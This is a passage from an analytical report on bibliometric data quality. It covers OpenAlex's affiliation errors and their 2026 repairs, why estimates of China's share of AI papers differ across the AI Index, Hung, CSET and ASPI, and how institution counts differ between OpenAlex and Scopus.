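In a reply in the same discussion, Simon van Bellen of Érudit, a Canadian platform for social science and humanities journals, traced such reading errors to the standard cover page on Érudit's articles. OpenAlex looked for affiliations in footnotes on an article's front page, so it often picked up the wrong text. Van Bellen checked every article–author pair for 2015–2024. OpenAlex had entirely correct affiliations for 61% of the pairs, a mix of right and wrong ones for 13%, and no correct ones for 26%.

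Érudit is probably an unusually bad case. Euan Adie, another user in the discussion, had compared OpenAlex with hand-checked data and found correct affiliations for around 80% of articles, a rate similar to that of commercial databases. Most of the rest had missing rather than wrong data.

It is unclear whether OpenAlex still infers authors' employers from other papers. Its list of sources for institutions doesn't include other papers, and it recently stopped making a similar guess, that the first author was the corresponding author when it couldn't identify one. OpenAlex's *A big improvement to our corresponding-author data* (2026) reports that this assumption was wrong in nearly half of cases and that OpenAlex now leaves the field blank. This suggests that OpenAlex would rather leave data missing than guess, but it doesn't prove that it treats employers the same way.

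### The repairs of 2026

OpenAlex updated Walden three times in January and February 2026. The largest reported repair to affiliations was to the table that links each affiliation string to an institution. According to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), 23.9 million strings were missing from this table, and adding them back restored institutions to about 20 million works. OpenAlex already had the text of these affiliations, so publishers did not cause the fault. OpenAlex planned to address another internal problem in the next quarter, institutions with no country code. A paper matched to one of these institutions can be counted for the right university but not for any country.

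Lost access to publishers' web pages is harder to fix permanently. Porter reports that OpenAlex turned to Zyte, a commercial web-scraping company, to regain access. If publishers get better at blocking scrapers, or ask OpenAlex to delete the data it has collected, coverage could fall again even if researchers list their affiliations as before.

Counts for past years have changed a lot since the release of Walden. In *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, a user reports that one university's total for 2024 rose 19%, from 7,951 papers in November 2025 to 9,492 in May 2026. The rise could be due to restored affiliations or newly indexed papers, and the user hadn't established which.

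Much of the loss has probably been reversed. In October 2026, Lovakov and Sterligov found 6.8% fewer links between papers and institutions in OpenAlex than in Scopus, for 200 German institutions and papers from 2020 to 2025. Walden alone had removed the institutions from 9.5% of the articles in Jahn's sample, on top of the earlier gaps. However, the samples differ, and a six-year total can hide a large loss in a single year. If each year had the same number of papers and the whole shortfall were in 2025, that year would still lack about 41% of its links.

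The lost affiliations probably explain much of the jump in the AI Index's unknown share, because the Index uses OpenAlex and both changes start with papers from 2024. An influx of poor records is a less likely cause, because the Index's total grew by only 6%. Such an influx could raise the unknown share in a count of everything in OpenAlex, where Haupka found that the number of repository records for 2018–2024 had grown from 7.1 million to 45.4 million.

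No published study seems to have measured the link directly, and Jahn's sample can't be used to estimate the size of the effect. In September 2025 only 5% of Jahn's 2023 articles had no institution, whereas the Index's unknown share for that year was about 21%. Many of the AI papers with no country must therefore be types that Jahn didn't study, such as conference papers and preprints. If Stanford HAI downloaded its data between the release of Walden and the repairs, some of the 2024 papers in its unknown category will now have a country. Looking up the same papers again would show how many.

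## China's share of AI papers in different reports

China's share of the world's AI papers is 17.8% according to the AI Index, 25% according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and nearly 36% according to Jason Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*. Some of the spread arises because the figures cover different years. But the AI Index and Hung both use OpenAlex, and about three-quarters of the gap between their figures for 2024 comes from how they treat papers with no known country.

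The Critical Technology Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, compares countries by their highly cited papers in 74 technologies, several of them branches of AI. It has no single figure for AI as a whole, so the table gives China's share for one branch, as Computer Weekly reported it.

| | AI Index | Hung, from OECD data | CSET | ASPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
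| China's share | 17.8% | 35.9% | 25% | 33.2% (advanced data analytics) |
| Years | 2024 | 2025 | 2019–2024 | 2019–2023 |
| Database | OpenAlex | OpenAlex | Five merged sources, including OpenAlex | Web of Science |
| Papers with no known country | In the total | Apparently left out | In the total | None reported |
| Counting rule | Whole, as a share of credits | Fractional, by author | Whole, as a share of papers | Fractional, by author, then affiliation |
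| Languages | English | No filter reported | English title or abstract | Almost entirely English |
| Definition of AI | Own classifier, computer science only | OpenAlex tags for AI or machine learning | Classifier trained on arXiv, all subjects | Unpublished search terms, top 10% by citations |
| Hong Kong and Taiwan | Not stated | Follows OECD naming guidelines | Usually separate from China | Not stated |

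Counting Hong Kong and Taiwan as part of China would make only a modest difference to China's share. CSET uses "country" for any place with its own code in the international standard, and both have one. ETO's *Singapore's no exception* also lists Taiwan separately from China when comparing research ties. Neither Hong Kong nor Taiwan is among CSET's ten largest producers of AI papers. France, in tenth place, has about 2.2% of the total, so adding both to China would raise China's share by less than 4.5 percentage points.

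### An example with five papers

Suppose a database holds five AI papers. The first has authors only in China. The second has one author in China and one in the United States, and the third has one in the United States and one in Canada. The fourth comes from India, and the fifth has no recorded country. China's share could be any of the following.

| | Unknown paper included | Unknown paper left out |
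|---|---|---|
| Whole counting, share of papers | 2/5 = 40% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Whole counting, share of credits | 2/7 = 29% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Fractional counting | 1.5/5 = 30% | 1.5/4 = 37.5% |

Differences across a row come from the unknown paper, and differences down a column come from the counting rule. China's share ranges from 29% to 50%, even though all the rules use the same records.

As in the AI Index, leaving out unknown papers doesn't affect the ratio between China and the United States, but the counting rule does. Whole counting gives the two countries two papers each, while fractional counting gives China 1.5 and the United States 1, because both American papers have a foreign co-author.

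### Two counts from OpenAlex

Hung downloaded ready-made files from OECD.AI, the OECD's AI Policy Observatory. The country shares in these files add up to 100% each year, so there is no "unknown" category. Yet OpenAlex has affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications, according to the OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note*. Hung's 35.9% is therefore China's share of roughly half the papers. If the 51% also applied to 2025, China's recorded share of all AI papers would be about 18%, close to the AI Index's figure.

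The OECD warns that the missing affiliations may lead it to underestimate collaboration, but it doesn't warn that they could bias country shares. Hung's list of limitations doesn't mention missing affiliations.

For 2024, Hung puts China's share at 33.1%, 15.4 points above the AI Index's figure. Removing the unknown papers raises the AI Index's figure to 29.2% and closes 11.5 points of the gap. The remaining 3.9 points could come from the counting rule, the definition of AI or the date of the download. But the same correction leaves a gap of just 0.4 points for 2023. Neither source seems to have changed its rules between the two years, while OpenAlex's affiliation data changed a great deal, so metadata may also explain part of the remaining 2024 gap. Hung's figure rises another 2.8 points in 2025, but Hung calls that year's data provisional.

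Poleg's count, also from OpenAlex, puts China's output at only about twice the American level in 2025, while Hung's puts it at three times. Poleg uses whole counting. For the counting rule alone to raise the ratio from two to three, foreign co-authors would have to receive 40% of the credit for American papers if they received 10% for Chinese papers. The 40% figure seems high, so the different definitions of AI probably matter too. Poleg counts only articles whose main topic is AI, whereas the OECD's tags don't have to describe a paper's main topic.

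Hung's long-run trend has a separate problem. China's share rises from 4.9% in 2000 to 28.7% in 2010, falls to 17.0% in 2015, then climbs again. The early peak coincides with OpenAlex's intake of Chinese-language papers from CNKI, which Zheng and colleagues identified. Those papers made up roughly 65% of China's papers across all subjects in 2010. If the same was true in AI, China's share without them would have been about 12%. The same correction lowers the 2005 figure from 18.3% to about 7%. China's share would then have risen in every interval.

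This also casts doubt on one of Hung's statistical findings. Hung tested for sudden changes of trend and found a break in 2012 for China, the EU and India, which he links to the breakthrough in deep learning and to Chinese investment in AI. But shares must add up to 100%, so when the CNKI papers tailed off, China's share would have fallen and other countries' shares would have risen, even if no country's research had changed.

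### The CSET corpus

CSET publishes its counts through its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). The counts come from the Merged Academic Corpus, which combines over 280 million articles from OpenAlex, arXiv, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and The Lens, a commercial database. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, CSET ignores the affiliations its suppliers have cleaned and runs the original text through its own matching software. It takes the country from ROR if the organisation has a record there, and otherwise from its matching model. CSET might therefore still assign the right country to the invented company Harbour Vision, which has no ROR record.

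In the whole corpus, 21% of articles have no author data and 28% of distinct organisations have no country. These figures don't measure how many AI papers lack a country, because an organisation with one paper counts as much as one with thousands. ETO's *Documentation* for its Country Activity Tracker says that the matching improves on the raw data, but that some papers still have no country or the wrong one.

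Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes CSET's counts as limited to papers with an English title or abstract. A paper in Chinese can therefore count if it has an English abstract. Readers may still think the counts cover Chinese-language research more broadly, because Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) republished them and described them as covering "English- and Chinese-language" publications. Earlier versions of the corpus covered Chinese journals better, but CSET has since lost access to those sources, and its AI classifier works only on English text. Omitting the other Chinese-language papers presumably lowers China's share, and ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac advises against using the Almanac to draw firm conclusions about China's total output.

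The Almanac credits China with 459,932 AI papers for 2019–2024 and the United States with 261,681, or 25% and 14% of the total. Hung's yearly shares for China over the same six years average about 26%, so much of the apparent gap between the Almanac's 25% and Hung's 36% comes from a difference in dates. The close match over the same years may be partly luck, because the two methods differ. If a fifth of CSET's AI papers had no country, for example, China's share of the papers with a known country would be 31%.

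Even the same records can produce different shares, depending on how the total is calculated. ETO's overall total includes papers with no country. Our World in Data adds up the countries' counts to get a world total, which leaves out those papers and counts international ones more than once. Dividing China's papers by that total won't generally give 25%.

The definition of AI has an even larger effect on absolute numbers. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports 273,900 Chinese AI publications in 2024, citing a white paper on the use of AI in science. The AI Index, which includes only computer science papers, counted fewer than that worldwide.

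### ASPI's highly cited papers

For each technology, ASPI selects the most-cited 10% of each year's papers. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, published on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, reports the latest results, for papers from 2021–2025. China leads in 69 of the 74 technologies, up from 66 in the previous update. It has overtaken the United States in natural language processing, where the American lead had been narrow. ASPI now rates machine learning as having a high risk of a Chinese monopoly. It gives this rating when the leading country has at least three times as many highly cited papers as the next country and eight of the world's top ten institutions.

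According to its *Methodology*, ASPI takes each country from the author's address and standardises its spelling, so that "USA" and "United States" count together. For institutions, it uses a dictionary of more than 2,000 names from 86 countries, built partly with ROR data. A false match in this dictionary would distort the ranking of institutions but shouldn't move a paper to another country. A false match can move a paper to another country in OpenAlex and CSET's corpus, because they usually take the country from the matched organisation.

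However, the institution rankings affect the monopoly rating, and they depend on how ASPI defines an organisation's boundaries. In 2024 it split the University of California into separate campuses but kept the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has 116 institutes, as a single entry. Neither choice is an error, but such a choice could cause a country near the threshold of eight institutions to gain or lose a "high" rating.

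Assigning a paper to the wrong country distorts national shares more when the set is small. *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) lists only 434 highly cited papers on AI algorithms and hardware accelerators for 2003–2023, with at most 90 in any year, while machine learning had up to 18,778 in a year. A country with 10% of the 90 papers has nine, and losing two to other countries would cut its share to 7.8%. In machine learning, a country with 10% would have about 1,878 papers, and losing two would lower its share by 0.01 percentage points.

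Random errors also average out less well in a small set. Suppose each of the country's papers has a 5% chance of being wrongly assigned to another country. The expected loss is half a percentage point in both fields, but the typical variation around it is 0.7 points in the smaller set and only 0.05 in the larger. ASPI's five-year totals reduce this problem but don't remove it. Wong Leung and colleagues warn that in a new field twenty years ago, a single paper could make the difference between ranking 20th and 2nd.

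Highly cited papers may have better records than others, as the AI Index's smaller unknown share for citations suggests. ASPI's data could therefore have a lower error rate than a count of all papers, though each error matters more. Errors are most likely to reverse a lead when it is narrow. At the peak rate in ASPI's 2003–2023 data, five years of natural language processing would contain about 5,400 highly cited papers, so moving 27 from one country to another would change the gap between them by one percentage point.

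Published criticism of the tracker is mostly about what citations measure. Marina Zhang (2023), in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, argues that ASPI's ranking of countries by citations doesn't accurately measure research quality, and objects to how ASPI handles self-citation. Zhang also questions whether China's centralised research system will be effective.

*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) notes that machine learning papers appear in both computer science and medicine, which have different citation rates, so a country's mix of fields affects its result. Wong Leung and colleagues respond to concerns about attempts to inflate citation counts by saying that they chose Web of Science partly for its strict selection of journals, and deliberately left out the Chinese and Russian citation databases. This keeps out many weak journals,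 but it can't stop researchers in good journals from favouring their compatriots when they cite. Wong Leung and colleagues also acknowledge that Web of Science probably favours countries where more people know English, which is a bias in the opposite direction.

Nobody seems to have published a check of the tracker's country links. Outsiders would find it hard to do one, because ASPI keeps its search terms secret to prevent manipulation, and its FAQ page, *Research*, offers data on only three technologies for free.

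### Which claims hold up

China leads the United States in the number of AI papers in every recent count here, under both counting rules and whether or not the total includes unknown papers. The exception, Digital Science's *Research on artificial intelligence*, covers an earlier period. It uses the Dimensions database and gives the United States 30% of AI papers for 2014–2023 and China 18%. The period alone is unlikely to explain this, because ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts China ahead by 25% to 18% for 2017–2022. Digital Science's range of fields, which includes computational mathematics, may explain some of the difference. A later Digital Science report also put China first for 2024.

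The size of China's lead is much less certain. China has 1.8 times as many papers as the United States in CSET's figures for 2019–2024, and three times as many in Hung's for 2025. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reports Digital Science's finding for 2024. Hung's figures for 2025 support that claim, with China at 35.9% and the other three at 27.2% together. But in the AI Index's known-only shares for 2024, Europe and the United States together lead China by 30.2% to 29.2%. That gap is small, and the Index's Europe may include countries outside the EU and the UK, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

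China's lead in highly cited AI papers is newer. In ETO's figures for 2017–2022, the United States had 36% of the most-cited tenth of AI papers and China had 31%. For 2019–2024, China had 33% and the United States 24%. A 12-point American fall is surprisingly large for two periods that share four of their six years. CSET updated its sources and matching model in August 2025, probably between the two calculations, so the update may explain some of the fall. Still, Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, which uses OpenAlex, also finds that China had overtaken the United States by 2022, and ASPI finds a Chinese lead in Web of Science. The lead is therefore fairly secure, but estimates of its size vary widely. CSET's ratio of Chinese to American highly cited papers is 1.4 for all of AI, while ASPI's is at least three for machine learning.

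Conflicting figures undermine the claim that Chinese papers now attract more citations on average than US papers. Hung finds that China passed the United States around 2018–2019 and averaged about 38 citations per paper by 2025, compared with 15 for the United States. ETO reports averages of 33.9 for the United States and 22.3 for China for 2019–2024. An average of 38 would be extraordinary for papers less than a year old, so Hung's figure may measure something else.

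Hung also credits China with about 48% of high-impact AI papers in 2025, but the threshold for "high-impact" may be very low. The *OpenAlex Methodological note* defines a high-quality paper as one with more than 0.946 citations per year, counting up to the next calendar year. If Hung used this category, a 2025 paper assessed in the year it came out needed only one citation to qualify.

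## Counts for institutions in OpenAlex and Scopus

If a database credits one of Leiden University's papers to another Dutch university, the total for the Netherlands is still right, but the totals for both universities are wrong. Counts for institutions therefore contain errors that cancel out in counts for countries. Mitchell, Johnson and Porter (2026), cited by Lovakov and Sterligov, found that OpenAlex and Scopus are both less accurate for institutions than for countries. Lovakov and Sterligov found an overall gap of 6.8% for 200 German institutions, but OpenAlex's results for single institutions ranged from no papers to almost twice the Scopus count.

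### Matching a string to a university

OpenAlex has linked over 150 million distinct affiliation strings to more than 130,000 institutions. Almost 200,000 of these strings refer to the University of British Columbia, and some contain stray formatting codes from a publisher's system.

Suppose a new paper gives an author's address as "Dept of Computer Sci, Univ of Brtish Columbia, Vancouver". The candidates from OpenAlex's matcher might include the University of British Columbia, other universities in Vancouver and other organisations with "Columbia" in their names. OpenAlex stores the match in a table of address strings, so one wrong match can affect every paper with the same string.

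The search for candidates can go wrong before any scoring. ROR's original method, from 2019, cuts a long string into pieces and searches for each one. It finds no match for one address at the University of California, Irvine, perhaps because the university's name contains a comma. A newer method, which ROR developed with Crossref, makes a single search and gets this address right. ROR designed it to produce fewer false matches, but warns that it can do worse than the old method on individual strings. OpenAlex had added the new method by January 2025, according to ROR's *Faster affiliation matching* (2025). It changed its matcher again in September 2026, so accuracy figures from different years describe different software.

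OpenAlex says that its matching has over 98% precision and over 90% recall for most academic institutions, but it doesn't describe the sample behind these figures or say which institutions have lower rates.

Precision and recall together determine how far a count is from the truth. If the database finds a fraction R of an institution's papers, and a fraction P of the papers it lists for that institution are correct, then

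database's count / true count = R / P

If recall is 90% and precision is 98%, the database reports 92% of the true number of papers. Borrego and Urbano describe a check for École des Ponts that found 93% recall and 76% precision, which would make the count 22% too high. An accurate total is weak evidence that the database matched papers to the right institutions. The count is exactly right whenever recall and precision are equal, even if both are 70% and three in ten of the listed papers belong to other institutions.

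### Checks at Leiden and Vienna

*Accuracy of affiliation information in open bibliographic data sources* (Van Eck, van den Boomen and Visser, 2025) compares OpenAlex's links between papers and Leiden University with those in OpenAIRE, another free database. It covers papers from 2020–2023 that are in both databases and that at least one links to the university, its medical centre or its observatory. Both databases link 30,374 of these papers to Leiden, only OpenAlex links another 4,548, and only OpenAIRE links another 7,293.

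They then opened 30 random papers from each group. All 60 sampled papers that OpenAlex had credited to Leiden named the university, as did 19 of the 30 that only OpenAIRE had credited to it. Scaling these results up to the full groups gives about 34,900 Leiden papers that OpenAlex found and about 4,600 that it missed, or 100% precision and 88% recall. By the formula above, OpenAlex's count for Leiden was 12% too low.

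The samples are too small to show that OpenAlex makes no false matches for Leiden. Even if almost 10% of the papers in a group were false matches, a sample of 30 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. The recall figure is probably a little too high, because the method can't detect papers that both databases missed.

OpenAlex missed 15 of the 19 papers because it lacked the text of the Leiden affiliation. For at most four, it had the text but failed to link it. This implies that the matcher found about 97% or more of the Leiden papers for which it had the right text. OpenAlex's figure of over 90% recall could therefore be correct for the matcher but overstate how complete a university's list of papers is.

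In *How Often Are University Affiliations Misattributed?*, Pacher (2025) compared over 4,000 papers from 2024 by TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, across OpenAlex, Scopus, Web of Science and Dimensions. Pacher checked several hundred discrepancies by hand. If each concerned a different paper, the databases disagreed about roughly a tenth of the university's output for the year. Pacher's examples of causes are publishers that don't supply structured data and researchers who ignore the rules for naming their university.

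### Organisations without a record

Large universities are easy to match because they have a ROR record and thousands of papers for training a matcher. In July 2026, OpenAlex checked some harder cases, which were organisations on the security watch lists of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. A false match to one of these organisations can delay a grant or start an inquiry into a relationship that never existed.

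OpenAlex identified 192 listed organisations with a ROR record and a combined total of about 4.24 million works. It screened the roughly 2.5 million affiliation strings linked to them for unrelated organisations with similar names, and removed 6,191 false matches. Some of these had also assigned papers to the wrong country. OpenAlex had matched the System Equipments division of Asahi Engineering, a Japanese company, to a Chinese entity on a US export-control list, and a firm called Engineering-Physics, Inc. to a Russian institute.

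The removed matches were only a quarter of one percent of the strings. But OpenAlex was looking for one kind of false match, so the full error rate must be at least that high. It also counted strings rather than papers, and didn't measure how many of the listed organisations' papers were missing.

The main cause was that the real organisation had no record, which is also why papers from Arizona's Optical Sciences Center were credited to a company. Small companies also tend to have names made of common words and few papers for a matcher to learn from. An engineer at OpenAlex explains in ROR's *OpenAlex case study* (2023) that an earlier matcher learned partly from artificial strings built from ROR data. An organisation without a record would have contributed no such strings.

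Such errors hardly affect the overall error rate, but they can badly distort the figures for one organisation. Suppose a company has 20 papers and a university centre with a similar name has 200. If the matcher assigns 5% of the centre's papers to the company, the centre loses 10 papers and the company's count rises by half. A third of the papers listed for the company then belong to the centre.

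Oldham Council, a local authority in the north of England, is an extreme case. Jeppsson (2026), in *Example of affiliation anomaly (Oldham council) and example use of LLM*, found that it ranked third in the world in OpenAlex for research on metals and thin films, with 1,230 works. When authors post a paper on the preprint server SSRN without giving an affiliation, SSRN adds a note saying so, and OpenAlex had matched this note to Oldham. Jeppsson counted about 400,000 links between authors' works and the council. Even if each link was on a different work, this would be less than 0.1% of the more than 500 million works in OpenAlex. Yet almost all the works listed for Oldham were wrongly attributed, with a few exceptions such as papers by a social worker who had been employed there.

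This error also affects counts by country. The SSRN papers had no stated affiliation, so an analyst should have counted their country as unknown unless a co-author supplied one. With the match to Oldham, the analyst would have counted them as British instead.

### German institutions in two databases

Lovakov and Sterligov compared OpenAlex and Scopus counts for the 200 German institutions with the most papers in Scopus. In the leading journals that both databases covered almost equally, Scopus had more papers from 2020–2025 for 68% of the institutions and OpenAlex had more for 28%. Half of the institutions had at least 10 fewer papers in OpenAlex than in Scopus, a small gap for a large university.

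The data are from October 2026 and reflect both the repairs made earlier that year and the new matcher. OpenAlex had 4.9% fewer links than Scopus for 2020, 8.2% fewer for 2024 and 6.6% fewer for 2025, so the six-year total doesn't hide a very large shortfall in any one year. The gap was larger before the new matcher, and Lovakov and Sterligov advise analysts who used older copies of OpenAlex to repeat their analyses.

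Thirty of the 630 journals that contained papers by these institutions accounted for 61% of the missing links. *Physics Letters B*, which publishes papers by very large teams, lacked 1,678 links, over half of those in Scopus. OpenAlex had 36% fewer links than Scopus in haematology and 20% fewer in oncology, but in chemistry and materials science the two databases had nearly equal counts for most institutions. An institution's loss therefore depends heavily on what its researchers study.

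Among publishers relevant to AI, OpenAlex had slightly more links than Scopus for journals of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, but 26% fewer for those of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. A department that publishes on the mathematics of machine learning could therefore lose more papers in OpenAlex than one that publishes on software.

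OpenAlex listed no papers for the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, while Scopus listed 159. A count of zero suggests a single fault in the institute's profile rather than 159 separate failures. The University of Lübeck had 775 papers in OpenAlex and 1,414 in Scopus, but the University of Koblenz had more in OpenAlex (134) than in Scopus (69).

These results probably make OpenAlex look better than it is, because German institutions and leading journals should have better records than most. Even in this group, 19 journals, nearly all in the social sciences and humanities, had no institution for more than half of their papers in an average year. Lovakov and Sterligov also compare the shares of articles without a country across all of Scopus and OpenAlex. They use this comparison to warn against concluding that "OpenAlex is now just like Scopus", and expect that less established journals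 and institutions in developing countries could give very different results.

### Why the counts differ

To find the causes, Lovakov and Sterligov examined 67 institution-journal pairs whose OpenAlex and Scopus counts differed by at least 30 papers. Both databases counted 18,193 of the same links. Scopus alone counted another 4,645, and OpenAlex alone counted another 1,645.

| Finding | Links only in Scopus | Links only in OpenAlex |
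|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex's entry for the author lacks the affiliation | 34.0% | – |
| The other database has no affiliation text for any author | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| The affiliation is ambiguous or names only a related unit | 16.5% | 0.2% |
| The databases group organisations differently | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Scopus's text doesn't clearly name the institution | 9.1% | 37.1% |
| The year or journal differs, or the search excluded the record | 6.4% | 35.1% |
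| Other | 0.6% | 3.9% |

In just two of the 4,645 cases, OpenAlex had the institution's name in the author's affiliation text but failed to link it. As at Leiden, most of the clear losses occurred because the text was missing or wrong before matching began. A better matcher would recover few of these papers, though it might help with some of the ambiguous ones.

Many differences involve no affiliation error. OpenAlex usually dates a paper by its first appearance online and Scopus by the journal issue. For 574 of the links found only in OpenAlex, Scopus dated the paper to 2026, so it fell outside the period.

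Scopus also makes mistakes, so it can't be treated as the correct record in the comparison. One physicist's article lists the University of Antwerp as the only affiliation. OpenAlex placed the author at an institute in Minsk, which moved the credit from Belgium to Belarus. Scopus listed Antwerp but added the German laboratory DESY without support in the article. For another paper in the same journal, OpenAlex correctly assigned one author to the Université Catholique de Louvain, while Scopus again assigned DESY. Only checking the published article could show which database was right. Because Lovakov and Sterligov picked pairs with large discrepancies, the percentages in the table don't apply to either database as a whole.

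### What counts as one institution

Two databases can match every affiliation correctly and still produce different counts for an institution, because they draw its boundaries differently. In February 2026, the main Scopus profile of Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München had 202,000 documents. Including its hospitals, institutes and other separately listed units brought the total to 239,000, or 18% more.

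*The prevalence and impact of university affiliation discrepancies between four bibliographic databases* (Purnell, 2022) found that the University of Carthage in Tunisia had 31 sub-units in Scopus, which added 78% to its total. Web of Science counted papers from the American University of Beirut's medical centre as the university's, but Dimensions treated the centre as a separate institution.

National research bodies pose the same problem on a larger scale. Donner, Rimmert and van Eck (2020), in *Comparing institutional-level bibliometric research performance indicator values*, couldn't find a separate entry in Web of Science for any of the 86 Max Planck institutes in their sample. The Max Planck Society had asked the database's owner to list it as a single organisation, and the owner then did the same for Germany's other large research organisations. ASPI's tracker also treats the Chinese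 Academy of Sciences and its 116 institutes as a single organisation. If the Academy had 11,600 AI papers, spread evenly across its institutes with no overlap, it could appear in a ranking as one organisation with 11,600 papers or as 116 institutes with 100 each. China's total would be the same in both cases, but the number of Chinese institutions in the world's top ten might differ.

OpenAlex uses ROR to decide which organisations belong to an institution. ROR can list one organisation as another's child or as related to it, and an OpenAlex search for a university includes its children but not its related organisations. The German Centre for Integrative Biodiversity Research has only a "related" link, so OpenAlex didn't add its papers to a university's total, whereas Scopus could. A physics research cluster had links to both the University of Würzburg and TU Dresden, so papers by its Dresden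 members could count for Würzburg even if nobody from Würzburg had worked on them.

Databases differ in how they credit papers published before a merger. Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi absorbed two other institutes in 2017. Scopus, Web of Science and Dimensions credited it with the papers those institutes had published before the merger, while Microsoft Academic kept the old names. A plot of the university's output over time would therefore show a sudden jump in Microsoft Academic but not in the other databases.

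An institution's counts also depend on the effort it puts into its own profiles. In Scopus, 92 of the 200 German institutions had no sub-units and 14 had ten or more, partly because Scopus lets institutions add and edit these units. OpenAlex now lets institutions' authorised staff correct matches, but they can't claim a paper whose affiliation text doesn't name their institution. Universities with staff to do this work will probably have more complete counts.

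Institutions' internal records offer another check on OpenAlex's counts. In the discussion that McCurley started, Euan Adie reported that the counts were within about 5–10% of customers' own records in all but one case. The exception was an international collaboration whose members sometimes named the collaboration and sometimes their home institution.

### How far rankings move

The 200 German institutions rank in nearly the same order in both databases, with a rank correlation of 0.993 (1 would be identical). The correlation is this high mostly because the institutions differ enormously in size. A large university that is missing a third of its papers will still rank above a small college, but its place among universities of similar size can change. The following six institutions have some of the largest relative differences between the databases, so they are extreme cases.

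| | Papers in Scopus | Papers in OpenAlex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Jena | 3,322 | 2,226 | −33% |
| Leipzig University | 3,164 | 2,599 | −18% |
| DESY | 3,030 | 3,230 | +7% |
| Kiel University | 2,938 | 2,349 | −20% |
| University of Düsseldorf | 2,799 | 2,408 | −14% |
| University of Duisburg-Essen | 2,642 | 2,208 | −16% |

Jena ranks first of the six institutions in Scopus but fifth in OpenAlex. DESY rises from third in Scopus to first in OpenAlex, and Düsseldorf rises from fifth to third, overtaking Kiel.

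Earlier studies found errors large enough to cause such changes, but didn't recalculate any rankings. Donner and colleagues tested Scopus and Web of Science against a German system that uses about 45,000 hand-built rules to recognise institutions. In hand checks, that system had a precision of about 98% and a recall of 96–98%, which makes it a good but imperfect standard. Scopus had a usable profile for 376 of the 445 institutions in the sample, and Web of Science for 91.

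In both Scopus and Web of Science, only 41% of the institutions covered had a paper count within 5% of the German system's. The typical error was 9.7% in Scopus and 4.5% in Web of Science. Average recall in Scopus was 82% when institutions were weighted equally and 86% when larger ones counted for more, so small institutions tended to lose a bigger share of their papers. Scopus found just 3% of the papers from one economics institute in Essen. The data are from 2017, and both databases may have improved since.

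Proportions were more reliable than totals. The share of an institution's papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth of their field was within 5% of the correct value for every institution in Web of Science and for 68% of those in Scopus. Losses that are spread evenly cancel out in a proportion, as they do in countries' shares.

Analysts who search for an institution by name get much less accurate counts. Donner and colleagues simulated a sensible user searching Web of Science for the most common form of each institution's name. The typical count was wrong by more than half, and 92% of the results for the Max Planck Institute for Biology belonged to other institutions. The search allowed extra letters at the end of a name, so it probably picked up institutes of biochemistry and other subjects whose abbreviated names begin the same way.

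Purnell compared databases in pairs, covering 18 Arab universities from 2014 to 2018 and using only papers that both databases contained. Depending on the pair, up to one in five shared papers had a discrepancy. Scopus and Web of Science agreed more often, with mismatches of about 2% in one direction and 7% in the other. Some errors placed papers in the wrong country. Microsoft Academic assigned papers from the colleges of information technology at two universities, in Iraq and the United Arab Emirates, to an institution in Pakistan called the College of Information Technology. Web of Science credited two papers from the Lebanese University to the United States, apparently because New Hampshire has a town called Lebanon.

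These studies suggest that paper counts can distinguish large institutions from small ones, but that a difference of 5–10% between neighbours in a ranking means little unless someone has checked their records. The risk of ranking institutions wrongly is greater when only AI papers are counted, because each institution has fewer of them.

### Affiliations taken up for payment

A correctly recorded affiliation can still mislead. In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that Saudi universities were offering highly cited researchers abroad paid part-time posts in exchange for adding the university's name to their papers. Universities have a motive to do this because many rankings reward the number of papers and citations. Purnell notes that being on a list of highly cited researchers makes a scientist more valuable to recruiting universities.

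Most second affiliations are probably ordinary joint appointments. *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (Schlager, Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025) describes multiple affiliations as increasingly common in research systems. A paper doesn't show whether an author runs a laboratory at the second institution or visits for a week each year.

Suppose a university that publishes 4,000 papers a year signs up 50 researchers who also work elsewhere and each publish 20 papers a year. Under whole counting, it could gain 1,000 papers, a rise of 25%, without any new research on its campus. Its country would gain a full credit for each paper that had no other author there. Fractional counting by author would reduce the gain, because each researcher's share of a paper would be split between the two employers.

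Better matching can't solve this problem, because every link is correct. An error might even reduce it. Purnell found that Dimensions and Microsoft Academic had dropped an author's second affiliation from their records of some papers. If the dropped affiliation was a paid one, the incomplete record would better show where the research was done.

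## Company laboratories and AI conference papers

AI papers are harder to attribute than papers in many other fields because many appear outside journals and many come from companies with laboratories in several countries. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted about 62,000 AI papers at conferences and a similar number in repositories such as arXiv, compared with 124,000 in journals. Journals usually collect affiliations at submission, but the affiliations on conference papers and preprints are often only in the PDF.

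### Affiliations at conferences and on arXiv

arXiv's metadata doesn't include authors' affiliations or countries, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). That study looked for email addresses in the text instead, and read the top of the paper if the address didn't reveal a country. It found a country for 92% of its papers. Email addresses are less useful for companies, because someone with a microsoft.com address could work in Beijing or Seattle. arXiv also registers its DOIs with DataCite, a different agency from Crossref.

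*Paper Copilot* (Yang et al., 2025) examines which of eight AI conferences release affiliations as structured data. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the three main machine learning conferences, do not. AAAI, a broader AI conference, releases only one affiliation per author, even if the paper lists several, so a researcher with posts at a university and a company can seem to work for just one of them. None of the eight conferences releases country data.

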